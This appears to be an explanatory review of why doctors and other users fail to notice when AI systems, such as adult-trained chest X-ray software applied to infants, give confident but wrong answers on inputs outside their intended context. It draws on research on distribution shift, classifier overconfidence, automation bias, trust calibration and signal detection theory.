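# How users fail to detect when AI systems act on inputs outside their intended context

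## What it means for an AI system to act outside its intended context

The intended context of an AI system is the set of uses, users, settings and kinds of input for which its makers designed and validated it. An input outside that set is an out-of-scope input. The system usually answers it in the same form as any other, and the people who supervise the system often do not notice. The answer may be right, but there is no reason to expect it to be, because nobody has checked how the system behaves on such inputs.

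Suppose a company trains a model to find disease in chest X-rays, using images of adults taken on one hospital's scanner. The model gives each image a score from 0 to 100, and doctors treat any score above 15 as a sign of abnormality. A technician at another hospital then sends the model an X-ray of a healthy four-month-old girl, taken on a different make of scanner. The model gives it a score of 88, which looks to the doctors like any other score.

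In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program intended for patients aged 19 or older, on 2,273 chest X-rays of children at a Korean hospital. In one healthy four-month-old girl, the program marked the thymus, a gland that is large in infants, as diseased lung tissue and a nodule, with a score of 88%. A 17-month-old boy who did have pneumonia scored 91%, so a doctor could not tell from the scores alone which result was wrong.

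### Permitted use, input range and competence

This case involves three boundaries that people often confuse. The permitted use is what the provider's instructions allow. The input range is what the training and test data covered. Competence is the range of inputs on which the system is accurate. The infant's X-ray falls outside all three, which makes it a clear but slightly misleading example, since many inputs fall outside only one or two.

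The program can still perform well on images that fall outside both its instructions and its training data, as its results for older children show. When Shin and colleagues excluded children aged two and under and all findings of an enlarged heart, the program's accuracy rose to 96.9%, compared with the 97–99% that the vendor reports for adults. This figure may somewhat overstate the program's performance. A single radiologist decided the right answers after seeing the program's results, and the program still missed about one in seven of the abnormal images. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* (Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a model that diagnoses coeliac disease from gut biopsies. The model was trained only on adults and tested on 708 children, some of whose slides came from a make of scanner absent from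 the training data. It detected 80% of the children with the disease, compared with 89% of the adults, and correctly cleared nearly the same proportion of those without it.

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained systems to children without adapting them, and all but two reported a loss of performance. The share of lung nodules detected fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. Performance usually drops when inputs fall outside the intended range, but the size of the drop varies so much between tasks and ages that nobody can infer it just from knowing that an input is out of range.

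An image can also fall within a program's instructions for use but outside its training data. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) studied a later version of the same Lunit program, with technical support from the company, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations. The developers had trained the program on 262,445 X-rays, all of adults, but its European certificate covers patients aged 14 and over. It can therefore be used on a 15-year-old, although its training data included no one that age. Similar gaps exist in other products. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI medical devices labelled for use in children. Their makers had validated 22 of them only on adult data, and for 99 there was no information either way.

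A system can also perform poorly on ordinary inputs. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study of patients referred from an emergency department, the program found only a third of the lung nodules, though the sample contained so few nodules that the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes a chest X-ray program in primary care that had an overall accuracy of 0.95 but detected just 48% of the abnormalities. Its accuracy was high because most of the conditions were absent from most of the images, and correctly reporting that a condition is absent counts toward accuracy.

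Finally, people can use an AI system outside its intended context even when the input is suitable. In 2023 the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, cleared a program called qXR-PTX-PE that moves adult X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung, or fluid around the lung, up the radiologist's queue. Its maker states that it should not be used to rule out these conditions. In testing it caught 190 of 201 collapsed lungs. A doctor who takes an unflagged adult X-ray as proof of a healthy lung is using the program outside its intended context, and at that rate would miss about one in eighteen collapsed lungs.

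### How inputs come to differ from the training data

Engineers sometimes record a system's intended context as an operational design domain (ODD), a technical description of the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might list road types, speeds and weather. For the chest model, it would list patient ages, views of the chest and scanners. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists an inadequate ODD first among the root causes of AI risk, because it limits both the testing of a system and the detection of unsuitable inputs.

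"Out of distribution" is a narrower, statistical term for an input unlike the model's training data. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) gives the standard example of a cow on a sandy beach. Training photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model may have learned to identify the animal by the ground. Yet any sensible operational design domain (ODD) for a program that names animals would include that cow. Being out of distribution is a common way of being out of scope, but an input can be one without the other. An out-of-distribution detector covers only the statistical part of the problem, because it scores how unlike the training data an input is and then can flag the input or withhold the answer.

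Distribution shift is a change over time or place that makes the cases in use differ from the training data. Groh sets out the formal version. Let *x* be the input and *y* the correct answer, and let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities in training and in use. There is a shift whenever P₁(*x*, *y*) ≠ P₂(*x*, *y*), and two special cases matter here:

- Covariate shift: P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The inputs change, but a given input still calls for the same answer.
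- Concept drift: P(*y* | *x*) changes and P(*x*) stays the same. The inputs look as before, but the right answer to them is different.

The new scanner in the chest example is mainly a covariate shift. Its images may be grainier or differently lit, but the same signs still indicate pneumonia. The child's heart is an example of the other kind, in which the same measurement calls for a different answer. Radiologists compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest, and Shin and colleagues give the normal limit as 50% in adults and 60% in newborns. A ratio of 55% therefore means an enlarged heart in an adult but a healthy one in a newborn. If the model also took the patient's age as an input, this difference would count as a covariate shift, so the classification depends partly on which inputs the developers chose. The infant's X-ray involves both kinds of shift, and Groh notes that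 most real shifts are mixtures.

Someone who monitors only the incoming images can in principle detect a covariate shift, but not pure concept drift, which doesn't change the inputs. Detecting concept drift requires comparing the system's answers with the correct ones.

Shifts can be less conspicuous than a baby. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for eye scans that worked well with one machine and poorly with another, until its developers added a step to standardise the images. It also cites a model for predicting acute kidney injury that raised more false alarms as the condition became rarer. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) audited the settings of British breast-screening machines because AI software learns from processed images and may do worse when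 a hospital processes them differently.

### Who can see the boundary

The provider builds the system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the user is the person who works with its outputs. In the chest X-ray example, these are the software company, the hospital and the doctor. Each has a different piece of the information that would show the infant's X-ray is out of scope.

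The provider knows the training data and the test results in detail, but normally never sees the girl. The hospital knows its patients, its scanners and how images reach the program, but it knows only what the provider has published about the training data. The published summary for qXR-PTX-PE is fairly informative. It reports that 74% of the training images came from India and 3.9% from the United States, and that the patients in the American test of collapsed lungs were 22 or older. It also calls the algorithm "vendor agnostic", meaning that it accepts standard image files from any manufacturer's machine. The maker did test on machines from several manufacturers, but accepting a machine's files does not guarantee equal accuracy on them. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that one breast-screening program behaved so differently on three machines that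 setting a separate threshold for each cut the number of flagged images by nearly a third.

Many summaries give less information than that. Laborie and colleagues cite a review of 213 radiology devices in which only four had clear labelling for use in children. For most, this information was missing or unclear. The doctor knows that the girl is four months old, but she may not know that this matters when using the program.

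Schnitzer and colleagues propose that the developer be mainly responsible for faults inside the AI system, in which they include data drift. A wider group, including experts in the field of use, would be responsible for the operational design domain (ODD) and the information given to users. The scheme is reasonable in principle, but the developer is the party worst placed to observe drift unless the hospital sends data back.

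### From an unsuitable input to an undetected failure

An input outside an AI system's intended context can do harm unnoticed only if the system does not flag it, the user does not recognise that it is out of scope, and the organisation's monitoring does not detect it.

An AI system can receive inputs from outside its intended context by accident. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* points to hospitals that treat both adults and children, where a program meant to sort adult head scans for bleeding could easily process a child's scan. This can happen because all scans are sent over the same connection.

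Whether the system then signals the problem depends on its design. SmartChest, a chest X-ray program that the FDA cleared in 2024 for patients 18 and over, returns the message "NOT PROCESSED" if the patient is under 18 or the image is a side view. This check would have stopped the infant's X-ray. But it catches only the cases its developers listed, so an adult's image from an unfamiliar scanner would presumably pass. A score can also serve as a warning if the developers have matched it to real probabilities. In the coeliac study, every child whose disease the model missed had a score in a middle range that the researchers had marked in advance as uncertain. The Lunit program's 88% came with no such warning. A wrong output that looks like any other and comes with no alert is a silent failure. Challen and colleagues argue that a system should refuse to make a prediction when its confidence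 is low or the input is unlike its training data.

When the system gives no warning, detection depends on the user, and two tendencies make it less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has so far been reliable. Challen and colleagues add that people catch the fewest errors when they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. Usage of these terms varies; *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from a Georgetown University research centre, uses "automation bias" for both. Psychologists have several competing explanations for these tendencies.

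Doctors can make two kinds of mistake as a result. A doctor who treats the healthy girl for pneumonia because of the 88% makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output. A doctor who misses a real illness because the program didn't flag it makes an omission error. In 2022, American radiologists publicly warned about omission errors because a program built for adults could move a sick child's scan down the queue (Laborie et al.).

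The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Neither always trusting the system nor always distrusting it achieves this. Shin and colleagues found that the adult program detected 98.5% of collapsed lungs in children, so a doctor who ignored it for every child would miss correct warnings as well as avoid false ones.

The last safeguard is the organisation's own monitoring, but simple averages are poor at catching this sort of failure. Suppose a hospital feeds the program 1,000 images a week, 20 of them from small children. If the program is 97% accurate for adults and 78% accurate for the children, the figure Agarwal and colleagues measured at ages two to six, the hospital's overall accuracy drops from 97.0% to 96.6%. Staff would probably put that drop down to chance, and only a separate count by age would reveal the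 failure among children.

Monitoring can work when people check the right things. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's breast-screening system at 12 British sites, in which its outputs did not affect patients' care. The system had done well in a test on 115,973 past mammograms, but the live run revealed a distribution shift, and the system needed a new threshold before anyone could rely on it.

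### General-purpose language models

The intended context of a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is much harder to define than that of a system built for one task. Groh suggests defining a task's context by asking what the task is, whom it is for, when and where it takes place, and why. A chest X-ray program has one set of answers to these questions, but a model that drafts letters, writes computer code and discusses rashes with worried parents does not, so it has no narrow operational design domain (ODD).

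The three boundaries still apply, but more weakly. The permitted use becomes mostly a list of prohibitions, which leaves a vast number of uses that are neither forbidden nor tested. Users can't see the input range, because the training text is enormous and providers seldom publish a full account of it. Whether a use is within bounds therefore depends mostly on competence, which is uneven. A good answer to one question is weak evidence that the next answer will be good, even when the two questions look alike to the user. A parent who uploads the four-month-old's X-ray to a chatbot may find no stated age limit.

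Deployers can set a narrower intended context, though it need not match anything in the model. Suppose a bank sets up a language model to answer customers' questions about their accounts. A question about the safe dose of a painkiller is out of scope for the bank, but such questions are common in the training text, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag it. Another customer asks about a fee that the bank introduced last week, which is in scope but appears nowhere in the training data. Unless the bank has supplied the current fee, the model may well give a plausible but wrong figure.

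## Theories of why people miss these failures

The bank's customer could catch a wrong fee either from a sign in the answer or by doubting the answer herself. Research on machine learning explains why the answer often contains no such sign, and research on attention and trust explains why people often fail to doubt it. Much of the research on attention and trust is decades old and concerns pilots and plant operators.

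### Why the output looks normal

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose a developer trains one to sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses. The model computes a raw score for each class, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into percentages:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The model always divides 100% among cat, dog and horse, its only classes, even if a user uploads a photograph of a chair. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores, so raw scores of 1, 1 and 6 give "horse" 98.7%, and so do scores of −9, −9 and −4. The lower scores might have shown that the picture resembles none of the animals, but softmax discards that information.

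One might hope that the chair would at least get about a third for each animal. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a very common type of network almost always does the opposite. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. As a result, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a larger and larger number *t*. At some point it enters a region that it never leaves, and from there on the scores are

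f(t*x*) = tV*x* + a

where V and a no longer change. The gap between the scores of two classes then normally grows in proportion to *t*, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap equal to *t*, the confidence is 73% at *t* = 1, 99.3% at *t* = 5 and 99.995% at *t* = 10. The evidence has not improved at all. The input has only moved further from anything in the training data.

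This result is limited in practice. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded, and a photograph is bounded because its pixels have a maximum brightness. The infant's chest X-ray is also not far from the training data in this sense, since it looks much like an adult's. The program probably failed there for a simpler reason, having learned that a pale patch in a certain part of the chest means disease, and an infant's thymus makes such a patch.

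Challen and colleagues tell a well-known, possibly apocryphal story in which the American army trained a system to find armoured vehicles hidden among trees. The system failed on a second set of pictures because all the vehicles in the first set had been photographed on a sunny day, and it had learned to recognise sunshine. Nothing in that training would make the system less confident about a sunny, empty forest than about a sunny forest with a tank in it.

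When developers match a model's scores to real probabilities, they use a particular set of cases, so the match may not hold for other kinds of cases.

Engineers can reduce a network's overconfidence on inputs far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU classifier and proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move away from the training data. Hein and colleagues train the network to give low confidence on artificial inputs. Covering all unfamiliar inputs would take a great many examples, so their method searches near each artificial input for the point where the network is most confident and lowers the confidence there. The error rate on the original task stayed about the same. Neither method guarantees a warning for an input that is out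 of scope but close to the training data, like the infant's X-ray.

Language models similarly produce text one fragment at a time, and at each step the softmax function divides 100% of the probability among all the fragments in a fixed vocabulary. A language model can write "I don't know" only if its training has made those words likely in that context. For a question about the bank's new fee, an ordinary-looking sum may well be more likely.

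### Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, and then ask a person to notice when the automation goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this contradiction in factories and aircraft, and argued that the person's new job is often close to impossible.

People miss these failures partly because it is hard to keep paying attention. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She added that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody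 has to notice when the alarm stops working.

The operator may also lack the means to judge. Companies install computers because they decide faster than a person or take more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only consider whether it seems acceptable. Silent failures seem acceptable, so the operator misses them. Bainbridge also observed that automation can hide a developing fault. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller that keeps topping it up will hold the level steady until the leak is too large to control. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a classifier that gives a chair a 98.7% probability of being a horse does not.

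Bainbridge's argument only partly applies to AI. Her operator watched a plant where almost nothing happened, whereas a doctor who reads X-rays makes a decision about every image. The doctor can often check the program by reading the image herself, but that takes time, and the hospital may have bought the program to save time. Bainbridge cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

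Users may also become less able to check AI output. Skills deteriorate without use, and Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, experience their successors would lack. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who trained before AI may be better at spotting its mistakes than one who has always worked with it.

Users are more likely to miss failures when a system usually works. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Christopher Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University, gives the example of a failure that occurs in 0.1% of cases across all users but that a typical user never experiences. He also argues that the more of a task people hand over to automation, the more it helps when it works and the worse they respond when it fails. He attributes the worse response to a loss of awareness, because people look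 less at the process and understand less about what the machine was doing when something goes wrong.

### The experiment on constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

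Twenty-four adults operated a simple flight simulation, using a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window and moving fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred on the gauges in every ten-minute block, and the computer corrected those it detected. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted. These were silent failures in the sense used here, although the gauges did show the fault.

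In the constant condition, the computer detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both conditions therefore averaged 4.5 missed malfunctions per block. The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

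In the first ten minutes the two conditions did not differ significantly. In every later block, people in the variable condition caught significantly more of the computer's misses, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. Detection in the constant condition stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, and people in the constant condition improved but still did not catch up.

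Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that how well people monitored the computer depended on whether its reliability changed. When reliability was constant, people whose computer missed nearly half of the malfunctions (56.25% reliability) did not monitor it significantly better than people whose computer missed one in eight (87.5%). Monitoring also depended on whether other tasks competed for attention. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability.

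An AI system that errs on a steady 5% of ordinary inputs resembles the experiment's constant condition, and its users usually have other work to do. But the experiment was small, and the computer failed far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still be a problem with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but they didn't test this. The malfunctions were also all of a familiar kind, so the experiment shows how people miss failures in general. Later laboratory tests have used unfamiliar inputs.

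In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used attention to explain findings like these, arguing that automation complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process. A person with several things to do shifts her attention away from whatever the machine seems to handle well. She may not look at the underlying information, or she may look at it without taking it in. Since the machine is usually right, her inattention usually does no harm, and each uneventful case encourages her to pay a little less attention to the next. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), who apply this idea to hospitals, call complacency partly "learned carelessness" and conclude that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs. If they are right, long experience with ordinary cases could make a user less likely to notice an out-of-scope one.

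### Trust that fits the average but not the case

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust, uses two terms that Parasuraman and Victor Riley proposed in 1997 for relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. It is a clear case of misuse to accept a score for an infant from a program whose makers assumed that the patient would be an adult. Disuse occurs when people reject automation that would have helped, as some operators did with automatic controllers in paper mills. False alarms are a common cause of disuse.

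Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They separate several ways in which trust can fail to match what a machine can do:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust.
- Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.
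- Functional specificity is how far a person's trust differs between the functions or modes of a system.

A numerical example shows why resolution matters so much for out-of-scope inputs. Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 cases, of which 980 are in scope and 20 are out of scope. It gets 5% of the in-scope cases wrong (49 errors) and 40% of the out-of-scope cases wrong (8 errors). That makes 57 errors in total, so the user sees an accuracy of 94.3%.

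A user who gives every answer a 94.3% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated on average. Her estimate is nearly right for in-scope cases, where accuracy is 95%, but far too high for out-of-scope cases, where accuracy is 60%. Her estimates have poor resolution, meaning they don't distinguish between the two kinds of case. Feedback on overall accuracy won't correct this, because it would only confirm the 94.3%.

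Random checks don't help much either. Suppose the organisation audits 1% of all cases. The chance that an audited case is an out-of-scope error is 8 in 1,000, so the auditors find one about once in every 12,500 cases the system handles. By then the system has made about 100 such errors, and there is a 37% chance that the auditors have seen none of them. If they do find one, it will be among about six ordinary errors, with nothing to suggest that it belongs to a group of cases in which the system is wrong 40% of the time.

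Asking users how much they trust a system does not reveal the problem. Wickens reports that trust and dependence are often weakly correlated, because people use machines they distrust when they are overloaded or a supervisor insists, and ignore machines they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI and argues that researchers should measure appropriate reliance directly. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, because a user who accepted all 1,000 answers in the example would be right 94.3% of the time without having distinguished any good answers from bad ones.

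### When a user should intervene

Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how readily a user should intervene. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator must decide whether a faint mark on a screen is an aircraft or noise. When the theory is applied to AI, the "signal" is an error by the system, and the user decides whether to check the answer.

Signal detection theory separates two factors that affect how many errors a user catches. Sensitivity (d′) is how well she can tell wrong answers from right ones, and the threshold (β) is how much evidence of an error she needs before she intervenes. She may miss an error because her sensitivity is low and nothing looks wrong to her, or because her threshold is high and she notices something odd but lets it pass.

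To find the best threshold, let p be the probability that an answer is wrong before the user looks at it. She then observes some evidence *e*, such as a strange phrase or an odd-looking image. Intervening is worthwhile if the expected cost of missing an error is greater than the expected cost of a needless check:

p × P(*e* | wrong) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × P(*e* | right) × cost of a needless check

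Rearranging this gives a rule. The user should intervene whenever the evidence is more than β times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless check / cost of a miss)

This simple version assumes that a check always reveals an error and that only misses and needless checks have a cost.

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless check. If a user knows only the overall error rate in the example, p = 0.057 and β is about 0.83, so slight evidence that the answer is right is enough to justify leaving it alone. If she knows that the case is out of scope, p = 0.4 and β falls to 0.075, so she should leave the answer alone only if the evidence is more than 13 times as likely with a right answer as with a wrong one. Knowing that a case is out of scope should therefore make her much more willing to intervene, even if the answer looks no different.

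Users can lose a lot by not knowing that cases are out of scope. Suppose a user receives 20 out-of-scope answers, eight of them wrong. Her impressions of how wrong the answers seem follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones (d′ = 1). If she checks an answer whenever her impression is at least 0.83 times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, she misses about two of the eight errors and makes four or five needless checks on average. Counting a needless check as one unit of loss and a missed error as 20, her total loss is about 44. If she lowers the threshold to 0.075, she checks nearly all 20 answers and catches almost every error, for a total loss of about 12.

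This calculation probably overestimates the user, because it assumes she can recognise out-of-scope errors as easily as ordinary ones. If the model is just as confident when it is wrong and the user knows little about the unfamiliar case, her sensitivity will be lower. Program designers might raise her sensitivity by having the program explain each answer better, and they could add an out-of-distribution detector to alert her when she should lower her threshold.

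### Bias or a reasonable response

Researchers often describe failures to check a machine as a bias, meaning a systematic departure from what would best serve a person's own goals, given the information they have. But checking takes effort, so if a machine is usually right, it may be sensible to check it rarely and accept that some errors will get through. Economists call this rational inattention, and on this view a missed error does not by itself prove bias.

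Janhonen and colleagues give some support to both accounts. They describe automation bias as a real danger to patients, but also say that people have generally found it worth adopting shortcuts that save effort and usually give the right answer. They consider such shortcuts understandable in clinicians who are tired and short-staffed.

In the signal detection example, whether a user should check an answer can depend on how much worse a miss is than a needless check. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless check, β at the overall error rate is 0.83. A user with no evidence either way should then check the answer, because neutral evidence counts as 1, which exceeds the threshold. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, β is 1.65, and the same user should accept the answer. The recommendation changes at about 16.5 times. Two observers could therefore watch the same doctor accept the same wrong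 answer and disagree about whether she was biased, only because they valued her time differently.

The accounts do make different predictions in some situations:

| Situation | If inattention is a bias | If inattention is a reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A miss becomes more costly, or a check becomes cheaper | Checking changes little | Checking increases |
| The machine makes errors more often, at a steady rate | Checking changes little | Checking increases |
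| Information in plain view contradicts the machine | People may still follow the machine | People act on the information |
| A credible label marks a case as out of scope | Checking increases less than it should | Checking increases to suit the higher error rate |

The 1993 experiment supports the bias account in one respect. A reasonable person should watch a computer that misses 7 malfunctions in 16 more closely than one that misses 2, but the participants in the constant condition did not. People in the variable condition caught many more failures, and there was no significant difference between the conditions in how well people handled the joystick or the fuel. If closer monitoring interfered so little with the other tasks, inattention is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. With only 24 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on those tasks.

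Other results from the same research fit the rational account better. People monitored the gauges very well when they had no other task, as one would expect if inattention is a response to competing demands. The experimenters had also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so they may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. Even the effect of variable reliability can be explained rationally, because people learn more about how far to trust a machine by checking it when its performance keeps changing than when it has been steady for an hour.

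*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* suggests that the process behind complacency could be quite simple. It describes a neural network model of human performance that accounts for the basic complacency effect, the effect of variable reliability, and the decrease in complacency when the machine occasionally hands control back to the operator. If one mechanism can produce all of these patterns, the patterns alone cannot show whether the behaviour is rational. Judging that requires comparing the behaviour with the best strategy available to the person, given what she knew and how much effort checking would have taken.

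Judging whether it is reasonable to skip a check also requires deciding whose interests to count. Checking takes the doctor's time, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed disease. If the doctor's employer judges her by how many images she reads in an hour, skipping checks may be reasonable for her and still be wrong for the patient and the hospital. Warning her about bias would then do little, because she may be responding accurately to her incentives.

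Another way to separate the accounts is to compare what people are told with what they experience. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced the system missing faults during training, and the others only heard that it might fail. Wickens recommends letting operators experience a failure in training, on the grounds that people learn more reliably from experience than from description. But a reasonable person could give little weight to a warning that a machine "might fail", because it doesn't include how often. A difference between the two groups therefore wouldn't be clear evidence of bias, even though both know that the machine can fail. A fairer test would give people the actual error rate and the cases it applies to.

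On both accounts, a user who cannot tell which inputs are out of scope will check them too rarely, either because she is biased or because she applies a threshold for checking that suits the average case. The accounts differ once she can tell. A clear and credible label should be enough to change her behaviour if her inattention was reasonable and she has the time and ability to check, but if it was a bias, she may read the label and accept the answer anyway.

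## Experiments on inputs unlike the training data

Most experiments on people working with AI cannot show whether users notice out-of-scope inputs, because they include none. Researchers usually divide a dataset at random, train a model on one part and show participants cases from the other, so the test cases resemble the training cases. In 2021, two groups of researchers also tested people on out-of-distribution cases. They reached opposite conclusions about whether people rely less on a model in such cases.

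### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained simple models on three datasets, leaving one kind of case out of each. The percentages below are the accuracy of people and models, each working alone, first on cases like the training data and then on the kind left out.

| Dataset | What to predict | Cases left out | People alone | Model alone |
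|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss court | Defendants under 25 | 60.9%, then 55.9% | 68.4%, then 55.0% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | Defendants under 26 | 60.0%, then 54.5% | 65.5%, then 56.1% |
| BIOS | Which of five professions a person has, given an online biography | Biographies under 281 characters | 63.5%, then 68.4% | 84.1%, then 76.6% |

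Neither people nor models did much better on the young defendants than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Liu and colleagues chose cut-offs to make the models' accuracy drop as much as possible. When they split the ICPSR defendants by sex instead, accuracy differed by only 1%, so leaving a group out of the training data doesn't always make a model noticeably worse at judging it.

Each task had 1,296 participants, all workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. After a few practice examples, each participant judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it, with no indication of which were which. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six groups of 216. One group worked without any AI. Two groups saw the model's predictions during the practice examples only, with coloured highlights showing which attributes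 or words had counted for and against each prediction. The other three groups also saw predictions and highlights while judging the 20 test cases.

People agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They also agreed less with its wrong predictions in all six groups for ICPSR and in three for COMPAS. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognise the model is more likely to be wrong about defendants unlike those in its training data.

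However, in ICPSR the drop also appeared in the group that worked without AI, who never saw a prediction and so cannot have been doubting one. When a question has only two possible answers, agreeing with a wrong prediction means making the same mistake as the model. The result shows that people and the model shared fewer mistakes about young defendants, but it doesn't show that anyone noticed a problem with the model.

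In all three tasks, people who saw the predictions during the test generally gave answers that matched the wrong ones on out-of-distribution cases more often than people who did not see them, although some differences between individual groups were not significant. Whether people saw the predictions was random, so seeing a wrong prediction seems to have led some of them to repeat it.

Lower agreement would help only if people were selective about it. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right predictions that a person agrees with, and *w* the share of its wrong predictions that she agrees with. With two possible answers,

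her accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose *a* is 0.55, as for young defendants in ICPSR, and she agrees with 70% of predictions whether they are right or wrong. She is then right 52% of the time. If she becomes more sceptical of every prediction and agrees with only 60%, her accuracy falls to 51%. If she agrees with 70% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones, her accuracy rises to 56.5%.

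Liu and colleagues found little of this selectivity among people who could see the predictions. Only one of the three groups that saw them during the test agreed significantly more often with right predictions than with wrong ones about young defendants, and it was the same group in both datasets. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the six groups in either dataset.

The profession task gave the opposite result. People agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies, usually by less than two percentage points, and in five of the six groups they agreed more often with its correct predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people rely on the AI when a short text leaves them unsure, and that a long text makes them confident enough to overrule it. That may be part of the explanation, but the pattern also appeared among people who saw no predictions during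 the test. Working alone, people named the profession correctly more often from short biographies than from long ones, and people who give more right answers tend to agree more often with a model's right answers.

Relying on the model was also sensible in this task. Seeing its predictions generally improved people's accuracy, even on short biographies, because the model's 76.6% accuracy on those was still higher than their own.

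Before the main experiments, Liu and colleagues asked 15 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to think aloud as they worked. One disagreed with the model because it treated a drug offence as a sign that a defendant would break the terms of release, and the participant considered such offences minor. Another could not see why a violent offence should count as a sign of compliance. Both participants objected to a general pattern in the model, and neither objection concerned whether the defendant resembled the training data.

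### Explanations that people could experiment with

Liu and colleagues hoped that experimenting with a model would help people find its weaknesses. Some participants could change a defendant's age or number of prior arrests with a slider and see whether the prediction changed. In the profession task, they could delete words from the biography. One group had these interactive explanations during both practice and test, and two others had them only during practice.

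Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, compared with the fixed highlights. In ICPSR, the group that had interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions the most, though not significantly more than the group with fixed highlights. One reason interactive explanations did not help may be that a slider shows what the model would predict for a 20-year-old, but not whether that prediction would be right. The model will give a prediction even if its training data included no 20-year-olds.

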